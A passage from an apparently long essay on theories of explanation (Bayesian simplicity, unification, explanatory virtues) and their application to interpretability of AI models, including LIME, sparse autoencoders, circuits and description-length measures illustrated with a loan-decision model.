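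Shogenji himself doubts that coherence contributes anything of its own. In the simple model he considers in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, a hypothesis's initial probability and the support it gets from each piece of evidence separately determine its final probability. He thinks coherence looks like a sign of truth because it tends to accompany stronger individual support.

### When simplicity is evidence

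Probability provides a better argument for simplicity, at least in one sense of the word. Suppose somebody tosses a coin ten times. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. A more flexible one is that it has some fixed chance of heads, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. The flexible hypothesis can fit any result, but its probabilities must add up to 1, so it gives each number of heads from 0 to 10 a probability of only 1/11, or 9.1%.

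The fair-coin hypothesis gives five heads a probability of 24.6%, and that result favours it over the flexible hypothesis by 2.7 to 1, even though the flexible hypothesis fits perfectly when its chance of heads is set to one half. The fair-coin hypothesis gives nine heads a probability of only 1%, and that result favours the flexible hypothesis by about 9 to 1. Bayesian comparison multiplies a hypothesis's initial probability by the probability it gives the data, which penalises flexibility without any added preference for simplicity.

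However, it doesn't penalise every kind of complexity. Suppose someone proposes that a magnet, a trick coin and a trained accomplice together ensured exactly five heads. This hypothesis gives the result a probability of 1, about four times what the fair coin gives it. We reject it only because we thought it very improbable to begin with, and the calculation doesn't justify that judgement. Measuring simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis and correct its errors, raises a similar problem, because we must first choose a language to state the hypothesis in.

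Glymour (1996), in *Why I am not a Bayesian*, objects that Bayesians can't adequately explain why scientists disdain theories with needless parts. For example, someone could claim that salt dissolves because of its chemistry and the consent of an undetectable spirit that never refuses. No observation could count against the spirit without also counting against the chemistry. A Bayesian can answer that the theory with the spirit claims more than the chemistry alone, so it can't be more probable. But this only gives us a reason not to assert that the spirit exists, not a reason to deny it.

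Elliott Sober calls these two uses of Ockham's razor, the advice not to assume more than necessary, the razor of silence and the razor of denial. He doubts that simplicity has one general justification. If two students hand in identical essays, a single source is a better explanation than two separate efforts, because people almost never write the same thousand words by chance. But wings evolved separately in birds and bats, even though inheritance from a winged ancestor would be a simpler explanation. Whether the simplicity of a single origin counts as evidence for it depends on how often such similarities arise independently, which we have to learn separately for essays and wings.

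Sober also points out that some statistical methods reward simplicity for a different reason. For example, the Akaike information criterion penalises a model for each adjustable parameter, because models with many parameters tend to fit noise in the data and predict new data badly. A model can therefore score well by predicting well, even if everyone knows it is false.

### Unification

Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. Before the kinetic theory, physicists had one law for how a gas's pressure changes with its volume and another for how quickly gases diffuse. With the theory, they could derive both from the motion of molecules, so they needed fewer independent assumptions, however long the derivations were.

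Independent assumptions are hard to count, because one can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead. On his account, the best system of explanations derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. He used this to argue that a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height. We could derive the heights of things from their shadows, but many things cast no shadow. We already need a pattern that derives an object's size from how it was made or grew, and that pattern covers flagpoles too, so the shadow pattern would add no new conclusions.

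Eric Barnes pointed out that this answer doesn't work for the eclipse. Newton's laws let us calculate earlier positions of the sun, earth and moon from later ones as easily as the reverse, and both patterns of calculation cover equally many conclusions. Yet the positions a week after the eclipse don't explain it. Unification may improve an explanation, but it doesn't replace causal direction.

Another difficulty is that a most economical theory may not always exist. In *On the possibility of inference to the best explanation*, Glymour (2012) studies one exact version of such inference, in which certain minimal theories are the candidates for the best explanation, and proves that under some conditions no such theories exist.

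### The loveliest and the likeliest

In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), Peter Lipton distinguished two meanings of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one the evidence supports most strongly. The loveliest is the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. The claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is very likely true, but it explains almost nothing. A good conspiracy theory is unlikely to be true, but it would explain many puzzling facts if it were.

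If "best" means likeliest, inference to the best explanation amounts to advice to believe what the evidence supports, and doesn't help us find out what that is. Lipton therefore argued that we use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. The difficulty is that we need a reason to expect the world to be lovely. Lipton called this Voltaire's objection, because Voltaire mocked the idea that we live in the best of all possible worlds. Lipton was mainly describing how people reason, and his description may well be correct, but it doesn't show that lovelier explanations are more likely to be true. Van Fraassen also objected that even if the loveliest explanation is usually the likeliest of those we have thought of, the true one may not be among them.

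People also have to agree about what makes an explanation lovely. Cabrera, in *Does IBE Require a 'Model' of Explanation?*, argues that rival philosophical accounts of explanation don't settle what "best" means, and that accepting several at once leaves it unclear how to rank explanations. Lange (2020) denies that any fixed list of virtues always makes an explanation better. In his view, what we should look for in an explanation of one fact depends on what we know about other facts. This fits Sober's examples, in which a shared origin is a mark of a good explanation for identical essays but a poor guide for wings.

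In *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, Woodward (2025) rejects inference to the best explanation and contrasts it with inference to the only explanation, in which the evidence rules out the alternatives. Inference to the only explanation is safer, but it needs much more evidence, which is often unavailable.

### Can probability score an explanation?

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, think that probability theory already contains the explanatory virtues. They start from Bayes' rule and take logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every explanation, the score of an explanation *E* given facts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is the sum of:

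- descriptiveness: the sum of log P(*x*ᵢ | *E*), or how well *E* predicts each fact separately;
- co-explanation: log [P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *E*) / (P(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *E*))], or how much better *E* predicts the facts together than separately;
- theoretical values, such as simplicity, which don't depend on the facts;
- whatever other initial probability the context gives *E*.

The ratio in co-explanation is Shogenji's measure, applied to the facts assuming *E* is true. Suppose a patient has a fever and low blood oxygen. Two diseases each cause a fever in half of cases and low oxygen in half of cases. The two symptoms always occur together in the first disease but are independent in the second. The diseases have the same descriptiveness, but the probability of having both symptoms is 50% with the first and only 25% with the second. Their co-explanation ratios are therefore 2 and 1. Wojtowicz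 and DeDeo suggest that conspiracy theorists overvalue co-explanation and undervalue simplicity, which seems to fit people who connect everything by adding hidden plotters.

The scheme helps show which part of a calculation a virtue belongs to, but it has two limits as a defence of the virtues. First, simplicity enters as part of the initial probability, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo allow any function that measures how straightforward an explanation is. The derivation doesn't show that simple explanations deserve a higher initial probability. Second, as they point out, the scores for descriptiveness and co-explanation depend partly on how somebody chose to record the facts. If doctors recorded "temperature minus oxygenation" instead of temperature, an explanation could become more descriptive and less co-explanatory, although the sum of the two scores would stay the same.

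In 2015 Clark Glymour argued against any attempt to measure explanatory virtues by probability. Glass tries to answer his objections in *Coherence, Explanation, and Hypothesis Selection*. One objection is that Newton's theory still explains the orbits of planets very well, although we know it is false, so a measure that depends on the theory's probability would give it a score of zero or no score at all. Glass answers that he means to compare only explanations that might still be true. This restriction is sensible, but it means the measure doesn't capture what makes Newton's explanation good.

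Glymour's objection about causes is harder to answer. Glass gives a set of probabilities for it, which we can read as figures for 1,000 patients:

| | Took the drug | Recovered with it | Did not take it | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 120 | 108 (90%) | 280 | 224 (80%) |
| Severe illness | 480 | 264 (55%) | 120 | 24 (20%) |
| All patients | 600 | 372 (62%) | 400 | 248 (62%) |

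The drug helps both groups, but sicker patients take it more often, and the two effects cancel exactly. Two well-known measures of explanatory power give the drug a score of zero because they compare only overall recovery rates.

Glass defends a different measure, the overlap between a hypothesis and the evidence. For the drug, this is the number of patients who took it and recovered, divided by the number who did at least one of the two. The drug scores 372/848, or 0.44, and not taking it scores 248/772, or 0.32. Glass considers this ranking correct. But the recovery rates are equal, so the drug scores higher only because more patients took it. If the rates were still equal but most patients had gone without the drug, not taking it would have scored higher.

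Glymour pointed to an alternative that measures the effect of intervening on the cause. If severity is the only thing that affects both treatment and recovery, giving everyone the drug would lead to 690 recoveries, compared with 440 if nobody got it. Glass replies that this measures causal influence, not explanatory power, because it ignores how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. But plausibility is a reason to believe that a patient took the drug, and doesn't affect how well the drug explains her recovery if she did.

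Glymour also doubted that the measures are good at finding the truth. In simulations that drew one piece of evidence at a time, the overlap measure had picked the true hypothesis nearly as often as choosing the most probable one did, and more often when the initial probabilities were uncertain enough. Glymour objected that this advantage shrinks rapidly as the evidence grows. Glass concedes this and proposes a new measure, which he reports is highly accurate in simulations. That accuracy doesn't answer the objection about causes, because a measure can find true hypotheses without measuring how well they explain.

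Roche and Sober (2022), in *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, criticise a condition that all the existing purely probabilistic measures satisfy. The condition is that one hypothesis scores higher than another if the outcome is more probable given the first than given the second, and less probable if the first is false than if the second is false. In the loan example, suppose 400 applicants owe more than 20,000 and the model refuses 170 of them, or 42.5%. It then refuses 30% of the other applicants, compared with 94% of applicants from district N and 7% of those from elsewhere. All these measures would rank the district above debt as an explanation of the refusals, although the model uses debt and ignores the district.

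## Proposals for ranking explanations of AI models

A purely probabilistic score can rank an irrelevant district above debt. One remedy is to apply a causal test first and score only the explanations that pass. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes this for mechanistic interpretability, which explains neural networks by what happens inside them. The proposal responded to a case in which two research teams gave contradictory explanations of how the same network carried out an algebraic task. Both explanations looked valid, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them.

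### Four conditions for entry

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare only explanations that meet four conditions:

- **About the model.** The explanation must concern the network itself, not the product built around it, which may add web search or a rule for picking words. Reading a chatbot's written reasoning explains the product, not the network.
- **About real parts of it.** A story in which the aether pushes a pen off a desk fails, because there is no aether.
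- **Causal-mechanistic.** The explanation must trace a step-by-step chain from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but gives no steps.
- **Falsifiable.** It must make predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

Requiring a chain without gaps is stricter than Woodward's theory. The explanation "income under 30,000" roughly meets Woodward's standard because it shows how most refusals would change if incomes changed. It would fail the stricter requirement because it leaves out everything between the form and the decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use their conditions to define one research field and don't claim that other kinds of explanation are useless.

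### The virtues and their formulas

They then compare the remaining explanations on about a dozen "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, not just more appealing to scientists. They take these virtues from Bayesian statistics, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch and Hempel's emphasis on laws.

Accuracy is the probability that an explanation *E* gives to the data *x* that researchers used to build it:

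Acc(*E*) = P(*x* | *E*).

Fruitfulness is the same quantity for data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed. It includes usefulness for practical tasks, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since made central to its work. The proposal also includes co-explanation, Wojtowicz and DeDeo's measure of how much better an explanation predicts the observations together than separately. For example, suppose random damage to a network tends to disable its ability to do two tasks together, rather than just one of them. An explanation in which both tasks depend on one shared part then scores higher than one in which they depend on separate parts that fail independently.

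The least familiar virtue is hard-to-varyness, which comes from Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves whenever her daughter makes her yearly visit to Hades. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and Australia refutes it. But its details are arbitrary, and any other grieving god would do just as well. The explanation that the Earth's axis is tilted doesn't allow such substitutions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

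hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*),

where *k* measures complexity. A local maximum means that no small edit to the explanation would raise its score.

We can try this on the loan model. Suppose that stating each condition costs 20 bits, and that each explanation predicts decisions with a confidence equal to its match rate. The scores in bits, for all 1,000 applicants and for a sample of 100 with the same proportions, are:

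| Explanation | 1,000 applicants | 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The full rule | −60 | −60 |
| "Income under 30,000" | −306 | −49 |
| "Lives in district N" | −386 | −57 |

With 1,000 applicants, the true rule scores highest by a wide margin. With 100, it scores lowest, and deleting two of its conditions would raise its score, so by this formula the true rule is not hard to vary. Even the district explanation scores higher, and only the entry conditions exclude it.

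The formula also misses part of Deutsch's idea. Replacing Demeter with another goddess changes neither the myth's accuracy nor its complexity, so its score stays the same and the myth could still be at a local maximum.

### How four methods rate

Clustering is the crudest method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess. It sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses the model's output for a typical member to represent the whole group. Researchers can simplify the explanation by using fewer groups, and can test how well it predicts the model's behavior. But clustering gives no causal steps, so it fails a condition that explanations must meet to be considered.

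Sparse autoencoders partly meet the causal condition, because they describe pieces that a causal explanation could use. Researchers usually judge them by how accurately they reconstruct the activations and how few dictionary items they need at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer description length to a count of items. For example, if a dictionary of 1,024 items has a single item for dogs and one of 1,048,576 items has a separate item for each breed, either can describe a poodle with one item, but specifying that item takes 10 bits in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one.

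They also suspect that autoencoder explanations are too easy to vary. Some dictionary entries help rebuild the activations but hardly affect the model's output, and researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary to improve the fit.

Circuits do well on causal steps and falsifiability, since researchers can intervene on the network and check whether the output changes as the circuit predicts. Researchers also want circuits to be complete. If *F* measures performance on the task, a circuit *C* of a model *M* is complete when

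|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

is small for every set *K* of the circuit's components. Suppose a network has a backup component that takes over when the main one fails. A circuit that omits the backup gives the right outputs until someone removes the main component from both. Then the network still works and the circuit doesn't.

A circuit should also be minimal, with no unnecessary components, but it can't always meet both demands while matching the model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the main weakness is that researchers tend to find one circuit for one task, with little interest in whether circuits share parts, and have no general laws about which circuits to expect.

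They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a formal guarantee of the model's accuracy. An explanation scores better if its guarantee is stronger and takes less computation to check. This is the only one of the four methods that they rate even moderately well on general laws. However, when they wrote, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

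All these marks are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements on a three-grade scale. They offer the formulas to make comparisons more objective, but don't calculate them for any of the four methods.

### Why three virtues come first

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness above the other virtues. They argue for this using what they call the straightforward explanation, which lists every calculation the network performs on an input. It meets all four entry conditions and is perfectly accurate. But it compresses nothing and predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary, since one can usually change a single weight (a number adjusted in training) slightly without affecting the model's performance. They expect readers to agree that this isn't a good explanation, and most readers probably will.

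This doesn't clearly support simplicity as a sign of truth, though. The list of calculations is too long to be useful to a human reader, but it is true by construction, so its length doesn't make it any less likely to be correct. Simplicity also counts twice in the top three, because hard-to-varyness already subtracts a penalty for complexity.

When the standards conflict, simplicity cannot make up for failing the causal condition altogether. Among explanations that meet that condition, Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest keeping every one that no rival beats on both accuracy and simplicity. For the loan model, we would keep both the full rule and the income rule, and would still have to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave such choices to researchers' goals, and they regard the right measure of simplicity as an open problem.

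### Matching outputs and matching steps

A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match the model's activations at each layer.

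Suppose one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 in turn, with running totals of 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both output 5,050. The second program is a behaviourally faithful explanation of the first, but it gets the steps wrong, and comparing their final answers would not reveal this.

The companion paper also sets three requirements for saying that activations represent a property. A probe must be able to read the property from the activations. Removing this information must make the model worse at its task. Inserting it into a run on a different input must make the model more likely to treat that input as having the property. A network that carried information about district N without using it would therefore not represent the district.

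Layer-by-layer matching conflicts with simplicity, because the most faithful explanation possible is the complete list of the model's calculations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that the right level of detail depends on the reader's goal. Someone who wants to guarantee a model's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. Someone also has to decide how to measure precision. These choices affect how much an explanation should include, but not which steps the network took.

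### Do the classic accounts already apply?

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argued in 2021 that AI needs no new account of explanation because four existing ones apply to neural networks unchanged: Hempel's deductive and statistical models, Salmon's account of causal processes, and a later account in which explaining something means describing the parts of its mechanism and what they do.

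Their main premise is that something can be an explanation no matter how complex it is. If we replace one law with a thousand smaller laws that together imply it, we can still deduce the event that the original law explained. We can therefore explain why a network labelled an image "cat" by listing the network's weights and architecture and the image's pixel values, and deducing the label from them.

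Páez objects in *Axe the X in XAI* that weights aren't laws. Hempel required laws to be general and said that a finite list of particular facts doesn't qualify. The objection seems right, so the deductive model does not apply unchanged.

Páez's second objection, that nobody can verify such an explanation, is weaker because it applies only to people who can't see the model's files. He argues that we have no direct access to a network's hidden layers and that many settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, anyone with the files can read every weight. The fact that training could have produced other weights doesn't make it uncertain which ones the model has.

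Páez also denies that networks have causal processes in Salmon's sense, because their units pass numbers to each other, not energy or momentum. This is a fair objection to Salmon's account, but it is weaker against Woodward's, because researchers can change an activation and see what happens to the output. Páez also thinks a theory like Woodward's would have been a more natural choice.

Erasmus and his colleagues say their thesis isn't about how good an explanation is, so it offers little help with ranking. The deductive model does put truth ahead of simplicity, because it requires true premises. A list of a billion weights qualifies as an explanation, but a one-line rule that is right 95% of the time doesn't, even if a reader would learn much more from it.

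### Statistical relevance in deep learning

Salmon gave up on statistical relevance as a complete account of explanation, but Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, thinks it can help us understand deep neural networks. Räz proves that Salmon's way of dividing cases into groups within which no further factor matters is equivalent to a minimal sufficient statistic. This is the most compressed summary of some data that keeps all the information about the quantity of interest. For example, if someone tosses a coin ten times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is a minimal sufficient statistic, and the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias.

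The information bottleneck theory connects Salmon's model to networks. According to this theory, a network implicitly solves a looser version of the same problem: it keeps information about the input that helps to predict the correct label and discards much of the rest. If the theory is right, then without mentioning causes, Salmon's model describes something about how networks succeed. Räz calls this kind of explanation "subcausal".

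Suppose the wolves in a set of training photographs usually stand on snow. Snow doesn't turn an animal into a wolf, but it is statistically relevant to the label "wolf" because the two are correlated, so a good summary of the photographs keeps it. An explanation that cites the snow may still be causally correct about the model, if the model uses the snow to assign the label.

### Useful simplifications

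Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and ask whether people understand a model. He judges understanding by what people can do, such as predicting what the model would do in other cases. To help people understand a complex model, he recommends simple models that imitate it, such as short decision trees. These need only be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and "causal enough". Scientists may need a detailed causal map, while other users may be able to tolerate some spurious correlations.

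Páez's own test limits that tolerance, because an applicant who relied on the district explanation would expect to get a loan by moving house. Simple rules can also have mixed results on the test. In an experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, which Páez cites, people who saw rules became better at identifying the factor behind a system's advice, but not at predicting its advice in new situations.

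*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) defends simplified explanations against the charge that they are mere rationalisations. Its main example is LIME, a program that makes many small changes to an input, records how the model responds, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Critics object that the linear model works differently from the original model and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that they prevent understanding. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they didn't interact, yet students who learn it understand gases better.

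In his view, a false simplification can help by making a model simple enough to grasp, showing which features make no difference, or drawing attention to one causal pattern among many. LIME did something like this when it showed that a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background.

In the loan model, such a simplification can identify the right factors but misrepresent how they combine. The applicant with an income of 35,000 and a debt of 25,000 would get the loan if he earned 5,000 more or owed 5,000 less. A linear model that draws its boundary through those two points treats the changes as interchangeable, so it predicts approval if he earns 3,000 more and owes 3,000 less. The lender's model would still refuse him, because he would earn under 40,000 and owe over 20,000.

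Fleisher can accept this in exchange for simplicity, but the comparison with the gas law then looks less favourable. Physicists know fairly well when the gas law fails, but an applicant with a LIME report probably doesn't know where its approximation fails.

When simplicity conflicts with causal correctness, Fleisher allows an explanation to contain errors about how the model calculates, but not about what it based the decision on. For example, if a lender says that it refused someone because of her low income, low income must really have driven the decision.

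### From the model to the world

The philosopher David Watson argued in 2022 that "fidelity" is ambiguous, because an explanation can be faithful to the model or to the part of the world that the model represents. Explaining the husky classifier's answers by the shape of the animal's muzzle would describe huskies accurately but hide the fault in the classifier. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, suggests that people avoid such confusion by stating both what they want to explain and what they are using to explain it. He accepts causal, statistical and mathematical explanations, so in his view some standards only seem to conflict because they apply to different questions.

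Scientists often train a network to predict something, explain the network, and treat the explanation as a discovery about nature. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that this inference fails even if the network predicts perfectly and the explanation describes it perfectly. Reliability is how well the network's predictions match what happens in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the network. Both can be perfect even if the network doesn't reach its answers in the way nature produces the outcome.

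The first example is a set of networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images, but faithful explanations showed that they relied partly on the markers radiographers use to label left and right. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

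Testing in more places exposed that problem but might not expose every problem of this kind. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test. A network that detects posture and a network that detects disease would then make the same predictions everywhere, so researchers couldn't tell them apart by how well they predict. An image of a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would distinguish them. But researchers would have to obtain that image deliberately, by altering an existing one or finding a ward that positions everyone alike, and they would need to know something about the disease or the hospitals to do so.

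A network that uses no misleading clues and is right about every possible input may still work differently from nature, just as the two programs reach 5,050 in different ways. Researchers could require the network to have the same causal structure as the disease, but then they would be supplying that structure rather than learning it from the network. Oh and Jin conclude that explaining a reliable model can at most suggest hypotheses about the world, and only if theory or independent evidence gives some reason to take them seriously.

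Emily Sullivan argued that scientists' poor understanding of neural networks doesn't limit what they can learn about the world by using them. Räz and Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that it does. If Oh and Jin are right, understanding the network better would still not be enough, because scientists also need evidence that the network works the way the world does.

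## Mathematical results on simplicity and on dividing credit among inputs

A program that picks explanations automatically needs a number for accuracy, a number for simplicity and a rate of exchange between them. The best-known example is LIME, which fits a simple model to another model's responses around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation as the simple model *g* that minimises

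L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*).

Here *f* is the original model, and L measures how badly *g* matches it, with a weight π that counts nearby inputs more than distant ones. Ω measures how complicated *g* is, for example by the number of inputs a linear model uses or the depth of a decision tree. Researchers call *g* a surrogate because it stands in for a model that is too large to read. Ten years later, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) still use this definition in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, for networks that predict which recipes people like.

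### The price of an extra condition

The formula depends heavily on the units of Ω. Suppose we score each explanation of the loan model by the number of decisions it gets wrong, plus a penalty λ for each condition. We also include an explanation with no conditions, which predicts that everyone gets the loan.

| Explanation | Errors | Conditions | Score if λ = 10 | Score if λ = 100 | Score if λ = 400 |
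|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 0 | 3 | 30 | 300 | 1,200 |
| "Income under 30,000" | 50 | 1 | 60 | 150 | 450 |
| "Lives in district N" | 70 | 1 | 80 | 170 | 470 |
| "Everyone gets the loan" | 350 | 0 | 350 | 350 | 350 |

The best explanation is the one with the lowest score. That is the full rule if λ is below 25, the income rule if λ is between 25 and 300, and the statement that nobody is ever refused if λ is above 300. The lender's model does not determine which λ to use.

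LIME replaces λ with a hard limit on the length of an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most *K* words or image patches and treated anything longer as infinitely complex. They kept *K* constant and left other values to future work. Choosing *K* has the same effect as choosing λ, since a limit of one condition gives the income rule and a limit of three gives the full rule.

Short surrogates can still be very useful. One classifier in the LIME paper sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on new examples, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These few words were enough to reveal a problem without a complete account of the classifier. However, if a model is very irregular even around a single input, no short linear surrogate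 will match it there, whatever the penalty.

Another approach, suggested by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, is to keep every explanation that no other explanation beats on both accuracy and simplicity, and let users choose. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) searches for decision trees of this kind. Ruling out every better tree takes too long on large problems, so the paper's method proves only that no slightly better tree exists. A much better tree may still exist. If "slightly" means one percentage point of accuracy, the district explanation could pass even though the income rule is equally simple and two points more accurate.

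In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) prefer to set a minimum level of faithfulness and then look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. They argue that this suits AI models because researchers have access to the whole model, whereas a scientist fitting a theory to noisy measurements has to guess which errors matter. In the loan example, a minimum of 99% agreement selects the full rule, and a minimum of 94% selects the income rule. A minimum of 90% leaves the income and district rules tied. Someone still has to choose the minimum, but "wrong about at most 1% of applicants" is much easier to discuss with a lender than a value of λ.

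*Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) applied this idea to written explanations of mathematical formulas. One language model describes a formula in words, starting with a single sentence about the overall trend. Another reconstructs the formula from the description alone. If the two formulas differ by too much at any of 200 test points, the first model writes a more detailed description, up to five levels of detail. The method succeeded in 84% of 250 runs, and about two-thirds of the successes needed only the lowest two levels. On one dataset, 90% of the runs passed even though the formulas accounted for only 12% to 30% of the variation in the data. This is the correct result for a test of faithfulness, because the descriptions only had to match the formulas.

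### Counting in bits

Description length puts errors and complexity in the same unit. We imagine sending the model's decisions to someone who already has the applicants' forms. We send an explanation, then the corrections, and count the bits in both. If an explanation is wrong about a fraction *p* of applicants, an efficient code for the corrections needs about

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

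bits per applicant. That is 0.286 bits at a 5% error rate and 0.366 bits at 7%. Suppose each threshold costs 10 bits, which is enough to pick one of 1,024 amounts, and naming a district also costs 10 bits.

| Explanation | Bits for 1,000 applicants | Bits for 20 applicants, one of them an exception to the income rule |
|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 30 + 0 = 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 |
| "Income under 30,000" | 10 + 286 = 296 | 10 + 6 = 16 |
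| "Lives in district N" | 10 + 366 = 376 | Depends on the 20 applicants |

The full rule gives the shorter description only if there are enough applicants, as with the score for hard-to-varyness, which uses the same arithmetic. With 20 applicants, stating the income rule and pointing out the exception takes fewer bits. The two descriptions are the same length at about 70 applicants, or at about 140 if each condition takes 20 bits, as it did in that score. So choosing a code implicitly means choosing λ.

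The district explanation can again beat the full rule. It gets every applicant right in about 23% of random samples of 20, and in those samples it takes only 10 bits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it posits, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can give different results. For example, writing out the first million digits of π takes more than three million bits, but a short program can print them.

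A short description may also be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore separate the description of a model's parts from the description that relates those parts to human concepts. Compressing the parts gives a better explanation only if it shortens the first description by more than it lengthens the second. They can calculate the length of the first, but the length of the second depends on the reader. They hope that the regularities a successful model uses are often ones people would recognise, but they call this a conjecture.

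### Short descriptions of activations

Training a sparse autoencoder to use as few items as possible can reward very large dictionaries, like the one with an item for each breed of dog. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising description length instead. If an input uses *n* items from a dictionary of *D*, and each item's strength takes *B* bits to state, the cost is at most about

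*n* × (*B* + log₂ *D*).

For one published autoencoder for the language model GPT-2, *n* is 65, *D* is 25,000 and *B* is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word). Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have a separate item for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. It would be as sparse as possible, using only one item at a time, but the formula gives about 2,006 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) The 2,006 figure is an underestimate, because it leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, and the number of items in the dictionary has 602 digits. The comparison also favours the autoencoder, which loses some information that the other two schemes keep.

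The two standards can give different answers about whether to split an item. Suppose 10% of inputs mention birds and 10% mention the colour blue, independently, so 1% mention both. A dictionary can have one item for each, or three items: birds only, blue only, and blue birds. The three-item dictionary is sparser, with an average of 0.19 items in use per input instead of 0.20. But its items take 0.954 bits per input to communicate, compared with 0.938 for the two-item dictionary. If 8% of inputs mentioned both, the three items would need only 0.685 bits, and a separate item for blue birds would be worth having.

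Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders on handwritten digits. The sparsest ones learned items that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the least sparse ones learned small fragments. The shortest descriptions used pen strokes that several digits share, which is roughly how a person might describe the digits. This is encouraging, but it concerns how to describe pictures of digits and isn't evidence that a network recognises digits by their strokes.

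### Short descriptions of parameters

A brief description of a network's activations may leave out how the network calculated them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split the weights of a small language model, with 67 million parameters, into simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few pieces as possible needed for any one input.

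They give an example of why using few pieces for each input isn't enough. Suppose we invent a separate piece for every training input, built to produce the right output for that input alone, and then add one more piece so that they all add up to the network's original parameters. Every input then needs just one piece, and every output is correct. But this is only a lookup table, and we could build it without looking inside the network.

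To rule out the lookup table, they require that removing any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need leaves its output unchanged. The table fails this test because pieces made for other inputs interfere when they are left in. Testing every combination is impossible, so they search for the most damaging ones. After 20 steps of searching, the worst combination found changed the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of difference, where 0 means no change, but after 320 steps the figure was 40.2. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore change the output drastically.

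Bushnaq and colleagues don't think an explanation has to survive every possible search, because a search may find a very rare combination that exploits tiny effects nobody cares about. Leaving those effects out makes the explanation slightly less faithful and much shorter. How much searching an explanation should survive is an open question.

They also ask what a short description should describe. A short list of active dictionary items describes activations, and a short list of parameter pieces describes what the network used. Neither list necessarily gives a short account of the calculation, because a few pieces can interact in complicated ways. The researchers regard their own measure as a stand-in and say that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a piece's calculation is.

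### Inputs that guarantee the output

Simplicity is more useful when it comes with a guarantee. One approach is to find a small set of inputs that, when held constant, keep the model's decision the same however the other inputs vary within stated limits. The set is minimal if removing any one input would break the guarantee, and minimum if no smaller set works.

Take the applicant with an income of 28,000 and a debt of 25,000, whom the lender's model refuses. The answer depends on how far we let the numbers vary:

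| Largest change allowed to each number | Minimal sets that guarantee refusal |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | The empty set: no allowed change gets her the loan |
| 6,000 | Income alone, or debt alone |
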